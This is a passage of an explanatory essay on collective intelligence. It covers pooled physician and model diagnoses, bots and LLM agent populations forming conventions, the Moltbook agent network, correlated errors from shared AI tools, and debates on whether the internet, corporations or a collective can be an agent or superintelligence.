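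A weaker member can improve a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Models omitted the correct diagnosis from their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, an individual physician listed it, most often in first place. When a physician missed the diagnosis, a model often supplied it. Physicians and models seldom put the same wrong disease first. When their lists are combined, the right answer collects points from several lists and rises above wrong answers that only one member gives.

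The analysis was done after the fact, and the physicians never saw the models' answers. The platform's editors chose the cases, probably leaving out many routine ones and some very hard ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper bound for real clinics. All five models are now obsolete. Newer models may make fewer errors that a physician could correct, but we can't tell from these data.

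A more recent experiment let physicians see the machine's suggestions. According to *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), the suggestions helped most with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where physicians had been weakest. But physicians sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one that the AI agent proposed.

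### Bots in human networks

In *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how a network of humans and machines will behave by studying only the humans or only the machines. They distinguish five situations, and a machine can help in one and do damage in another.

In competition, members want things they cannot all have, as when a program wins an online auction with a last-second bid, or when trading algorithms react to one another. In coordination, everyone gains if their choices fit together. Cooperation is harder, because each member would do better by leaving the effort to others. Contagion is the spread of information, behaviour or emotion between members. Bots can speed it up by repeating a false story. In collective decision-making, the group has to turn many judgments into one choice, as the physicians and models did.

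The best-known experiment on coordination used very simple machines. For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people and placed them in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Players had to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched. Groups easily get stuck in this game because a player whose colour differs from all her neighbours' has no reason to change it, even if her choice leaves someone two steps away without a free colour.

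Shirado and Christakis added three bots to some networks, and these bots occasionally picked a colour at random. The random choices sometimes made things worse for a bot's neighbours, but they also forced those neighbours to move, and a stuck group could then find an arrangement that worked for everybody. Bots with a small amount of randomness, placed in central positions, cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent, and they helped most with the hardest networks. People also changed how they played with each other, so the benefit reached players with no bot beside them.

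The bots in this game had less information than the people, but they helped by disrupting arrangements the group had settled into, much as people in sparse networks keep searching after someone has found a decent answer. The researchers chose how much noise to add and where, so the result shows that a designer can make a mixed group work better, but not that such groups improve on their own.

Changing who deals with whom can also sustain cooperation. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 networks decided whether to contribute to a common good. Such contributions usually decline as players tire of free riders. Bots that knew only their own part of the network intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent at the start to 79.4 per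 cent at the end.

How people respond also depends on whether they think they are dealing with a human or a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Some partners were bots, and the researchers sometimes lied about which ones. People cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but this difference disappeared when they learned that the partner was a bot. A law requiring machines to identify themselves would therefore protect people from deception but may also make them less cooperative.

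### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) asked whether a population of AI agents, with no humans in it, can settle on a convention, like shaking hands or driving on the left, without anybody proposing one.

The researchers used 24 copies of a language model. At each step the software paired two copies at random, and each picked a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each copy had a record of its last five encounters but no information that it belonged to a larger group. The researchers ran the game with four models, and each time the whole population ended up using one letter. Three of the models did so within 15 rounds, and populations of 200 also reached agreement.

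Some letters won more often than others, although all should have been equally likely to win. Some of this came from preferences the models already had. When the list included the whole alphabet, for example, copies chose A from the start. Other preferences appeared only through interaction. Given just Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no history showed no real preference, picking M 50.8 per cent of the time. After two failed encounters, copies that had played M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third encounter M's share was 56 per cent, and every further match on M made the next one more likely.

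A regulator who tested a single copy of this model would have found no bias, but a population of copies would still have drifted towards the letter M. That drift is harmless when the choice is between letters. Ashery and colleagues suggest repeating the test with norms about race or gender, where a similar drift would not be harmless.

The researchers also added copies of the model that always played the letter the population had not settled on, to see how many it took to overturn the convention. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent. For the models, it ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter had become the convention. A few hostile agents might therefore overturn the convention in one population but fail in another.

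These agents agreed on a letter, though nobody had instructed them to. This was easy compared with finding a cure for a disease, because any letter would do and the researchers had written a reward for matching into the instructions.

A fair test of group problem-solving must also account for computing power. A thousand agents use roughly a thousand times as much computation as one, and more computation often gives better answers without any teamwork. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, therefore propose dividing the group's performance by the best that a single agent can do with the same total computation. If ten agents solve 60 per cent of a set of problems, and one agent with ten times its usual computation solves 66 per cent, the ratio is 0.91 and the group has done worse than the single agent. Only a ratio above 1 counts as a gain from working together.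 Like Vaccaro and colleagues' measure of synergy, this ratio compares the group with the best alternative.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. As on the discussion site Reddit, agents write posts, comment on them and vote them up or down in thousands of communities, called "submolts". Many of the agents also work as personal assistants or programming tools, and some write about "my human". A few observers thought the site marked the moment when AI agents would begin to advance rapidly on their own.

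Moltbook's size accounts for some of the excitement. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site's homepage claimed over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. On those figures, at least 1.3 million agents, nearly half, had never written a post.

The agents behaved in some ways like people on online forums. Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 of them for a month in *MoltNet* (2026) and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a measurement in which the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution of attention than in human social systems.

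Imitation alone would make a group of language models look much like a society. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including forum posts in which people praise, scold and copy one another. A model that continues such text plausibly will do the same. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the posting on Moltbook is social or an "as-if performance". Resemblance to a human forum can't settle the question, because both explanations predict it.

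Upvotes don't settle whether Moltbook's agents are collectively intelligent either. Agents can see what others have voted for, so popularity can feed on itself as it did on the music website. To show that they solve problems collectively, agents would need to work on a problem with a checkable answer, such as a fault in a program, and do better together than one agent with the same budget. General chatter on Moltbook can't be scored this way. Some agents may well have picked up useful techniques there, but people can do the same on a human forum without the forum being intelligent.

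It is also unclear how much of the activity was the agents' own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the interaction loop. That is true of the site's rules, but a person installs each agent and can tell it what to write about. Moltbook recognises an agent by its API key, a string of characters that a program sends to identify itself, and linking the agent to a human operator is optional. The key shows only that the sender has it, not whether a model or a person wrote the message, or whether one person is running a thousand accounts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is rightly careful, saying only that agents "may operate autonomously".

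The security firm Wiz found an exposed Moltbook database that revealed millions of API keys. In the title of its report, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), Wiz called Moltbook a network that "any human can control." Anyone with a stolen key could have posted as the agent it belonged to. It may be impossible to determine how much of the activity humans steered, and dramatic posts deserve the most suspicion because people had the most reason to plant them.

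Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to Reuters. A single company could acquire it, and could presumably shut it down, whatever the agents there were doing.

### When many people ask the same model

How much an average gains from adding people depends on how alike their errors are. Suppose each of *n* people makes an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*. If nobody is biased in a known direction, the expected squared error of the average is

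*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

When the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and the expression approaches zero as the group grows. When *ρ* is 0.3, the expression can never fall below 0.3*σ*². A thousand such people are then about as accurate as three independent ones, and a million are hardly better. The worry is that if everyone consults the same few AI models, each person may become more accurate, which lowers *σ*², while their errors become more alike, which raises *ρ*.

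Using several models gives less protection than one might hope. Zöller and colleagues found that their five models, from five different companies, agreed with each other more than with physicians, and that the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. Agreement among five models is therefore weaker evidence for a diagnosis than agreement among five physicians of similar skill who have not consulted each other. This is probably the most informative of the recent measurements, because it compares people and models on the same 2,133 cases.

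Vaccaro and colleagues faced this problem in their own work. AI agents built on OpenAI's models searched for, read and coded the 420 papers, so the researchers used a model from another company, Anthropic, to check samples of the results. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and found no wrong figures in 30 papers. The researchers acknowledge that this agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because models from different companies may make similar errors. They also checked some results themselves, but only in small samples.

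The loss can also affect tasks that have no right answer. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which generative AI made individual writers' work more creative but the work as a whole less diverse. Each writer has a good reason to use the tool, and the harm from work becoming more alike falls on no one in particular.

People's errors are not independent even without machines. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people diagnosed cancer with or without help from a predictive AI system. Without it, they were right 67.8 per cent of the time on average. Majority votes in simulated committees raised this to 70.5 per cent. Independent errors would have raised it to 75.6 per cent, but many people misdiagnosed the same cases.

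When people made diagnoses with the AI system's help, their score for shared errors fell from 47.1 to 25.7. Individuals became more accurate and gained more from pooling their answers, probably because the system corrected many of the mistakes that most people were making and left more scattered ones. Contrary to the worry, AI assistance reduced both *σ*² and *ρ*.

The two sets of results are compatible. A shared tool removes some common errors and introduces others, and the balance depends on how often the tool is wrong and how readily people then follow it. The balance was favourable in a cancer task with one good classifier. It could be quite different for a question on which the leading models all make the same mistake and most people have no opinion of their own. These experiments covered particular tasks and a few thousand people at most, so they can't show how alike the judgments of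 several billion internet users have become.

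## Whether the internet acts as one agent

Since there is no second internet to compare with the first, Heylighen argues from the way the network works. If it learns much as a brain does, he reasons, then calling it a brain is more than a figure of speech. His argument, which he spreads over several papers, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People and devices exchange and store information over the internet.
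2. Connections that prove useful grow stronger, and useless ones fade.
3. The network as a whole thereby solves problems that no person or computer in it could solve alone.
4. So the network as a whole is one distributed intelligence.

A collective intelligence might still not be an agent, meaning something that forms judgments and goals and acts on them. The distinction bears on whether law can govern the internet, since people who fear that it has escaped control tend to picture it as having its own purposes.

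### How a network might learn

Few people would dispute the first premise. Heylighen (2007), in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, adds that people can copy information without limit, unlike matter or energy. One person's discovery, such as a new way to avoid the flu, could in principle help people everywhere within days. He concedes that it will more likely get lost in a mass of less relevant material, because the internet grew too fast to develop rules that coordinate its users. Both happened in the coronavirus pandemic. In January 2020 Chinese researchers posted the virus's genome online, and vaccine designers abroad started work within days. The internet later carried false claims about the finished vaccines to millions of people.

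The premise also requires a single network. Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ calls a split into rival global brains very unlikely, because the less successful bloc would have to open up to the other, as happened in the Cold War. But China has since built a large and successful internet industry while blocking many foreign platforms, so a country can evidently separate itself considerably and still prosper.

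The second premise depends on stigmergy, a form of cooperation in which one individual changes the surroundings and the change prompts others to act. For example, an animal crosses a field and flattens the grass. The next animal finds the flattened strip easier to walk on and flattens it further, and eventually there is a path that no animal meant to make. Ants do something similar when they leave scent on trails to food. Heylighen sees the same process in Hebb's rule for neurons and in PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages. PageRank divides each page's score among the pages it links to and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. People who add links for their own reasons thus produce a ranking that helps strangers.

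But reinforcement depends on use, and use is a poor guide to usefulness when people follow one another. Two equally good pages might start with one link each. Every newcomer then links to one of them, with a probability equal to that page's current share of the links. The shares eventually settle, but the first page's final share is equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 100 per cent. Half the time, one page ends up with more than three-quarters of the links. The music website in Salganik and colleagues' experiment produced a milder version of this effect with real listeners.

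Ants have some protection against such accidents. Scent evaporates, so a trail that no longer leads to food disappears. Some ants also wander off the trail, and according to the FAQ, a colony whose ants never did so would starve once the known food ran out. A web link stays until someone removes it. Heylighen and Bollen proposed a scheme for weakening unused links, but Heylighen acknowledged in 2007 that nobody had yet applied it to the web as a whole. Recommendation systems do rank neglected items lower, but they promote whatever scores well on the measure their owners choose, which is often clicks or viewing time. The second premise is therefore about half right, because the network does strengthen some connections at the expense of others, but usefulness is only one of the things that determine which.

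Heylighen's best evidence for the third premise is Wikipedia. A typical article, he writes, has a few dozen authors who have never met and who interact only by changing each other's text. Their revisions tend to keep good passages and remove poor ones. No single person could write an encyclopaedia of that size. However, the people who write it are a small part of the internet, and the trading computers, thermostats and video streams contribute nothing to it. His other examples, such as open-source software, are also problems that only part of the internet solved.

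Heylighen's *The Global Brain* defines distributed intelligence as an ability to solve problems that comes from the coordinated interactions of many people and their technology, and is not located in any one of them. By that definition, Wikipedia and a hospital both have distributed intelligence. But a network can contain many intelligent groups without being a single intelligent thing, so the definition doesn't settle whether the internet acts as one agent.

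Heylighen varies in how much unity he claims for the internet. The FAQ says that the global brain is not an autonomous entity and would cease to exist if people stopped using the network. The 2007 paper predicts that the internet will direct and eventually control people's interactions. In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen expects it to acquire a practical version of omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and perfect benevolence within a few decades. The modest version in the FAQ is hard to object to, but the later forecasts need much more than the three premises to support them.

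### A home or a mind

In his 1990s essay *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, recognised that a network full of clever programs might not be clever itself. He wrote that a program that searches the web from one computer has the web as its home but not as its mind. Putting many such programs online would no more produce a web mind than wiring pieces of brain tissue together at random would produce a working cortex, because the parts also need the right organisation.

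Goertzel thought that this organisation was within reach, and that the web would supply the computing power. He estimated that a machine made of 100,000 of the best chips of 1996 would take three years to build. With chip speeds doubling every eighteen months, it would by then be only as powerful as 25,000 new chips. The world's linked computers avoid this problem because their owners keep replacing them. But companies now train their largest AI models in purpose-built data centres with many thousands of chips side by side, the kind of machine that Goertzel expected to be obsolete on completion. When an AI agent built on such a model goes online, the web is its home in Goertzel's sense.

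*The Search for Internet Intelligence* (2011), a post on the American technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, asks how anyone would recognise a mind in the network if one existed. Kelly had once estimated that the web's links and transistors together were about as complex as a brain's synapses and neurons. He didn't think this proved anything, since the web might still be a "mega-toaster", an enormous machine with no surprises in it. He and the neuroscientist David Eagleman proposed a search modelled on the one for life in space. Astronomers can look for any signal that stands out from random noise, but the internet is already full of intelligent signals from people. A searcher would have to filter those out, and would first need a definition of intelligence to know what to keep.

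Kelly asked sceptics to name the minimum evidence that would convince them. A reasonable answer would include a boundary between the system and its surroundings, a place or process that combines information from its parts, fairly stable goals, and actions it takes as a unit.

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, borrows the idea of an autopoietic, or self-producing, system from biology. Such a system is a network of processes that makes its own components and so separates itself from its environment, as a living cell does by making its own membrane. Countries and firms don't qualify because they take in people, goods and knowledge from outside, so Heylighen applies the idea only to global society, which has no other society to import from. He proposes the atmosphere and the Earth's crust as its boundary, comparing humanity to a hermit crab that uses a shell it didn't grow. He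 also counts the police, the courts and the army as an immune system.

This gives human society a boundary of sorts but not the internet, because the internet doesn't make its own cables or users. Using the planet's shell as the boundary also makes the test too easy, since anything confined to the planet would pass. The comparison of armies to an immune system is more interesting, but armies belong to states and mostly guard them against other states. Heylighen claims, more carefully, that treating society *as if* it were an organism helps us understand it. Even then, he thinks society is more like a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also survive on their own, than like an ant colony.

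*Cognitive Development of the Web*, by Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) of the Global Brain Institute, defines a system as cognitive if it selects which events matter and what to do about them, and if the choice depends partly on its own state. They say that a thermostat just qualifies, but a simple calculator doesn't, because the buttons alone determine what it displays. By this standard the internet contains billions of cognitive devices, but for the whole internet to qualify, it would have to do some selecting as a whole.

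Heylighen thinks the internet does act as one agent. He compares the web with the "global workspace" that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed to explain consciousness. In Baars's theory, specialised parts of the brain compete for attention. The winning part's information goes out to all the others, which turn their resources to it while rival information is suppressed. But no item on the web goes out to everyone. A story that dominates one platform in one language may never appear on another, and many platforms show each user something different. The network probably came closest in the first weeks of the 2020 pandemic, when a large part of the world focused on one subject, though without agreeing on what to do.

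Another way to judge how integrated a system is would be to disconnect part of it and see what stops working. In January 2011 the Egyptian government disconnected almost the entire country from the internet. Egyptians lost a great deal, but search engines, banks and encyclopaedias elsewhere carried on. An aircraft maker could not carry on without its wing designers. By this test, the internet's ability to route around damage, which Heylighen counts in its favour, is evidence that its parts don't depend on each other very much. Brains also survive some damage, so the difference is one of degree.

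The FAQ predicts that the global brain will adopt humanity's goals, including the odd tastes of individuals, and will find jazz for one user and baroque music for another. Those tastes can coexist, but the internet also serves both a hospital and the criminals who lock the hospital's files for ransom. The aims of the people using the network already explain what happens, and attributing both aims to the network adds nothing to that explanation. The internet as a whole also doesn't sign contracts, make threats or keep promises, although many firms and governments do so through it.

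### Three judges and a contract

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has motives for how things should be, and can act to bring the world into line with those motives. A group agent does this collectively, and consistently enough for others to treat it as one actor. Majority voting doesn't guarantee that consistency, because a majority can endorse judgments that contradict each other.

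The standard example comes from the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. They all accept the legal rule that he is liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and he breached it. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) set out the votes that cause trouble:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
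|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet the majority holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable, which contradicts the rule they all accept. If each judge tossed a coin for each of the first two questions, this pattern would occur in 6 of the 64 equally likely combinations, or about 9 per cent of the time.

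List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the example illustrates a general impossibility. When questions are linked as they are here, no procedure for turning members' judgments into collective ones can meet three conditions and always give complete and consistent answers. The procedure must work for any combination of consistent views the members might hold, treat the members equally, and decide each question only by how the members judged that question, using the same standard for every question.

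The three judges are enough to show why. Under the last two conditions, whether the court adopts a statement can depend only on how many votes it has. If two votes are enough, the court adopts "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "he is not liable", and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the court can't adopt "there was a valid contract", so to give a complete answer it must adopt the opposite, which has one vote. One vote must then be enough, and "he is liable" also has one vote, so the court finds him liable under a contract that it has declared invalid.

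*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), a sequel, compares this result with economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that a similar problem arises when groups rank three or more options.

A group can escape this dilemma by giving up one of the conditions. If the court votes only on whether there was a contract and a breach, and then applies the rule, the defendant pays. If it votes only on liability, the defendant doesn't pay, and the court has no collective view of the reasons. It could also let the presiding judge decide everything. The same judges with the same opinions can therefore reach opposite verdicts, depending on a procedure that somebody has to choose.

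Sometimes the members' views fit a pattern that makes a special procedure unnecessary. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) showed that majority voting stays consistent if the members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, so the group is as consistent as she is. The three judges can't be arranged this way, because each is alone on one question and all three would need to stand at an end of the row, which has only two.

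If the court votes on the premises and applies the rule, it holds the defendant liable even though two of its three judges think he isn't. To predict what the court will do next, in an appeal or a similar case, one has to look at the court's record as well as its members' beliefs. This is List and Pettit's main reason for treating some groups as agents in their own right.

### Four candidates

Corporations meet List and Pettit's conditions fairly well. A board adopts a budget, accountants reconcile the figures, and lawyers check that new contracts don't conflict with old ones. A company can keep to a policy for decades while its entire staff changes. Some companies lobby against rules they praise in their advertising, but a chief executive or board has the authority to resolve the contradiction. A company that couldn't stand by its commitments would be hard to treat as a legal person.

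Wikipedia is a borderline case. Its editors argue at length on discussion pages, volunteer administrators lock articles and block accounts, an elected committee rules on the worst disputes, and a foundation in the United States owns the servers. Heylighen leaves this out when he writes that contributors need no hierarchy, plan or direct communication. These procedures often make a single article consistent, but they do much less across articles, and two articles can give different dates for the same battle for years. The English Wikipedia did act as a group agent, for at least one purpose, in January 2012, when its editors debated a bill on online piracy then before the American Congress, decided to protest, and blacked out the encyclopaedia for a day.

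The price system processes more information than Wikipedia and has no editors. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin becoming scarce, perhaps because a mine has closed. The price rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less tin or switch to something else, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine. Nobody could collect all the facts about who needs tin and what each of them could use instead, but the price gives every user a reason to act as if somebody had.

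Trading even keeps prices consistent with one another. Suppose a euro buys 0.80 pounds and a pound buys 1.25 dollars, so a euro exchanged through pounds yields exactly one dollar. If a bank pays 1.05 dollars for a euro, a trader can turn one euro into 1.05 dollars, the dollars into 0.84 pounds, and the pounds into 1.05 euros. Traders who do this soon push the rates back into line. The three exchange rates are then consistent, as the court's three judgments should be, without a committee coordinating them.

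The price system has no goal. The FAQ says that the market's goal is to satisfy demand, meaning the public's collective desires. But only desires backed by money count as demand, so a hungry person without money adds nothing to it. A better sign that something has a goal is that it looks for another way to reach it when the first is blocked. If a government doubles the tax on cigarettes, some smugglers will look for a way around it, but the price system will produce new prices without trying to restore the old level of smoking. As the FAQ points out, governments can steer markets with taxes and subsidies, so law can influence a system that isn't an agent.

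The internet as a whole fails all of the conditions. The Internet Engineering Task Force and ICANN may be group agents within their own narrow work, but neither can form a view about vaccines or taxes on behalf of the network. No procedure turns internet users' opinions on linked questions into a consistent set, and nobody has asked for one. List and Pettit mention appointment committees and trusts as typical groups that have to produce such a set, because an outside authority gives them decisions to make on stated principles. When one web page contradicts another, two people disagree, but the network hasn't changed its mind.

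So nobody can order the internet to do something the way a court can order a company. Regulators also face particular firms, agencies and people, some of whom will plan against them, rather than a single opponent that could do so.

Neither the internet's intelligence nor legal control over it depends on whether it has conscious experiences. Researchers measure intelligence by performance, courts fine companies without asking whether they feel anything, and governments regulate rivers, which feel nothing. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people who believe consciousness arises entirely from physical organisation will find it hard to deny that the United States is conscious. Its citizens exchange enormous amounts of information, and the country monitors its own condition, reacts to threats and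 describes itself to others. Materialists attribute consciousness to rabbits, and would attribute it to suitably complex aliens, because of much the same features. Schwitzgebel presents this as a consequence that materialists must confront and doesn't claim to know that it is true. Someone could extend the argument to the internet, where consciousness would matter mainly to whether switching off the network could wrong it.

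### Goals that nobody chose

If a court of three can reach a verdict that most of its judges reject, an organisation of a hundred thousand people might pursue something that hardly any of them want. The American inventor and computer scientist Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, thinks this is already happening. He says people who worry about a future superintelligence with its own goals are overlooking corporations and nation states. People set up a corporation to serve its founders, shareholders, employees or customers, but it ends up serving none of them exactly. In his view, none of these groups controls it, and heads of state constantly complain that people overestimate their power.

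He describes corporations as hybrids of people and technology, and thinks information technology has made them stronger in two ways. It lets them hold together at sizes where they used to fall apart, and it prevents employees from bending the rules. A clerk could once ignore a senseless or unkind policy, but now the software enforces it even when she wants to help the customer. Large firms use their resources to buy better computers, which help them gather more resources. On this account, AI systems are becoming the nervous systems of organisations that already had goals.

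Hillis's main example is Facebook. He says nobody there decided to help conspiracy theorists find each other, and that their groups emerged from the company's business model. But this shows an unintended effect, not a goal. If managers delete the groups, some users will try to bring them back, but the company won't. The company will, however, look for a new source of revenue if a regulator cuts off some of its advertising income. Revenue is therefore a goal, but one that Facebook's founders and investors chose.

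The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who took part in the same discussion, offered a better candidate. The owners of a small restaurant want to make money and stay in business. A huge chain will often also try to influence how governments regulate restaurants and what customers like to eat. Its founders may never have intended this, because it only makes sense for a large company. Many large organisations seem to have goals that none of their founders chose. It probably goes too far to say that no member chose them, since some manager hires the lobbyists.

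The psychologist Alison Gopnik accepted that corporations and states are a kind of superhuman agent but doubted that their goals must conflict with ours. She said that such agents date from industrialisation, and that as they grew, people on average became healthier and had fewer accidents. She also asked what was new, since Josiah Wedgwood's pottery works enforced company policy on its workers in the eighteenth century. Hillis replied that factories of that time couldn't do this very effectively, and then that the change he has in mind includes the railway and the telegraph. His second answer concedes a lot, because if the transition has been going on for two centuries, governments have had that long to learn how to deal with it, and they have sometimes succeeded.

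The physicist Seth Lloyd objected that between 1730 and 1850 the average person in England grew shorter, ate worse and died younger, as people left the countryside to work ninety hours a week in factories. Historians disagree about how general this decline was. But it is compatible with the long improvement Gopnik describes, because most of that improvement came later, partly through legislation. In 1847, for instance, Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours. The history Gopnik appeals to therefore shows that people can do well alongside very powerful organisations, but not that they would have done so without laws restraining those organisations.

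Tom Griffiths, who studies human and machine learning, explained how an old goal can become more harmful without changing. Any objective that a company sets leaves something out, but the damage is limited while the company is bad at pursuing it. A newspaper that wants readers' attention can only guess which headline will hold them, but a platform can test thousands of versions and keep the one that holds them longest. The platform or its users then find out what was wrong with maximising attention. This seems a stronger reason for concern than Hillis's claim that the goals belong to nobody, because it applies even when a named person chose the goal.

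### Whether anything steers the whole

Heylighen expects the internet to drift towards good results even if it has no goals of its own. He argues that any shared medium in which people's changes accumulate tends to develop into a "mediator" that coordinates those people to their mutual benefit. For example, hiking paths and dirt roads developed into a network of streets and highways with lanes and traffic signs.

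The biologist Joseph Bak-Coleman and his colleagues take the opposite view in *Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior* (2021). Natural selection had a very long time to shape how ants forage and how fish shoal, and groups that coordinated badly left fewer descendants. Online networks are a few decades old, and no comparable process ties their survival to the welfare of the people in them. Technology has connected far more people, changed who is connected to whom, altered how accurately information travels, and let algorithms influence who sees what. Bak-Coleman and his colleagues see no reason to expect a good result without intervention. They want the study of collective behavior to become a crisis discipline like conservation biology, in which people have to act before the evidence is complete.

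Selection can't act between whole internets while there is only one. Heylighen could answer that it acts on websites and rules, which compete for users. It does, but a platform survives by earning enough money, which only sometimes coincides with its users' welfare. His own example also fits his argument poorly, because although paths may become roads through use alone, public authorities chose to add most of the lanes and signs.

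*Intelligence as a Planetary Scale Process* (2022), by the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the astrobiologist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker, sets a more demanding standard than connection or computing power. It reserves the term "planetary intelligence" for collective knowledge that operates on a planetary scale and helps keep the planet's systems working. By this standard the Earth has an "immature technosphere", because our technology damages the systems it depends on. It would become mature if technology and living things sustained each other. Adding a billion devices to the internet would not make it more mature unless that changed what people do to the air and the oceans. Corning (2023), in *Superorganism*, believes that a global superorganism is emerging but says that its survival depends on close cooperation and collective self-government.

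Protecting the ozone layer is perhaps the best example so far of what they have in mind. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone above Antarctica had thinned severely. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals responsible, and later tightened the limits as new measurements came in. Atmospheric concentrations of those chemicals have since fallen. This arrangement has everything a governor needs, including a chosen limit, which the traffic map lacks. But the limit came from a treaty, at a time when few people outside universities and government had internet access.

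## Whether a collective can be a superintelligence

A system can be very intelligent without having goals of its own, so the internet might be a superintelligence even though it doesn't act as one agent. Hillis uses the term for corporations and nation states, which do have goals. Whether the term fits any of these depends on how much better than people a system has to be, and at which tasks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a copy of a human mind running on a computer at ten thousand times normal speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly better at thinking, so it could do things that we can't do however long we try, just as we do things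 that no chimpanzee can. A collective superintelligence consists of "a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance in many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

### A moving threshold

Bostrom's definition requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system", which includes groups as well as individuals. Humanity as a whole far exceeds any single person, since it can make smartphones and eradicate smallpox. But present-day humanity and the internet are themselves current systems, and a system can't outstrip itself, so neither is a collective superintelligence by this definition.

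An online reading group that read the book in 2014 found this puzzling. In *Superintelligence 5*, its session on the three forms, one participant objected that a threshold is of little use in an argument if it differs between kinds of system or moves over time. If something special happens when software reaches a certain level of intelligence, the participant argued, we should expect something similar when an organisation reaches that level. Another replied that the definitions are rough, and that Bostrom mainly cares about a machine that could become invincible, which nobody expects of Wal-Mart or South Korea.

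Bostrom knew that the baseline matters. He noted that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and that today's humanity could be regarded as approaching superintelligence by the standards of that time. If the baseline were 2014, when his book came out, evidence could at least settle the claim about the internet. Today's network translates languages and predicts the shapes of proteins far better than the 2014 network did, but it would be hard to argue that it is vastly better at governing, preventing wars or raising children.

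### A planet with 700,000 Einsteins

Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one in every 10 billion people is a scientist like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth's 7,000 trillion inhabitants include 700,000 of them. Bostrom expects the inhabitants to develop new ideas and technologies very quickly.

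Phil Goetz, a member of the reading group, objected that progress depends less on the number of geniuses than on how well a society recognises and spreads their ideas. If scientists on Earth publish 3 million papers a year and each scientist reads 200, each reads one paper in 15,000. On MegaEarth they would publish 3 trillion, and a scientist who read 200 would see one in 15 billion. Many of the 700,000 Einsteins would also make the same discoveries, and discovering general relativity again would add nothing.

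Goetz counted the most significant advances in science and technology using four lists. He found that the number per scientist fell 1,000- to 10,000-fold from 1800 to 2000. The number of journals grew by about the same factor, so he guessed that the number of scientists had too, which would mean the total output of recognised advances had hardly changed. He concluded that, to a first approximation, adding more scientists now achieves nothing.

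This is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Goetz hadn't published the analysis, and people who compile lists of great discoveries may simply pick about the same number from each period. Other participants thought earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, were fairly simple. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking flawless sheets of graphene and boron nitride, attaching wires at exact spots and then destroying the base underneath. He also asked whether anyone believed science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

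Better data exist for particular technologies. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Either harder problems or worse organisation could explain this result.

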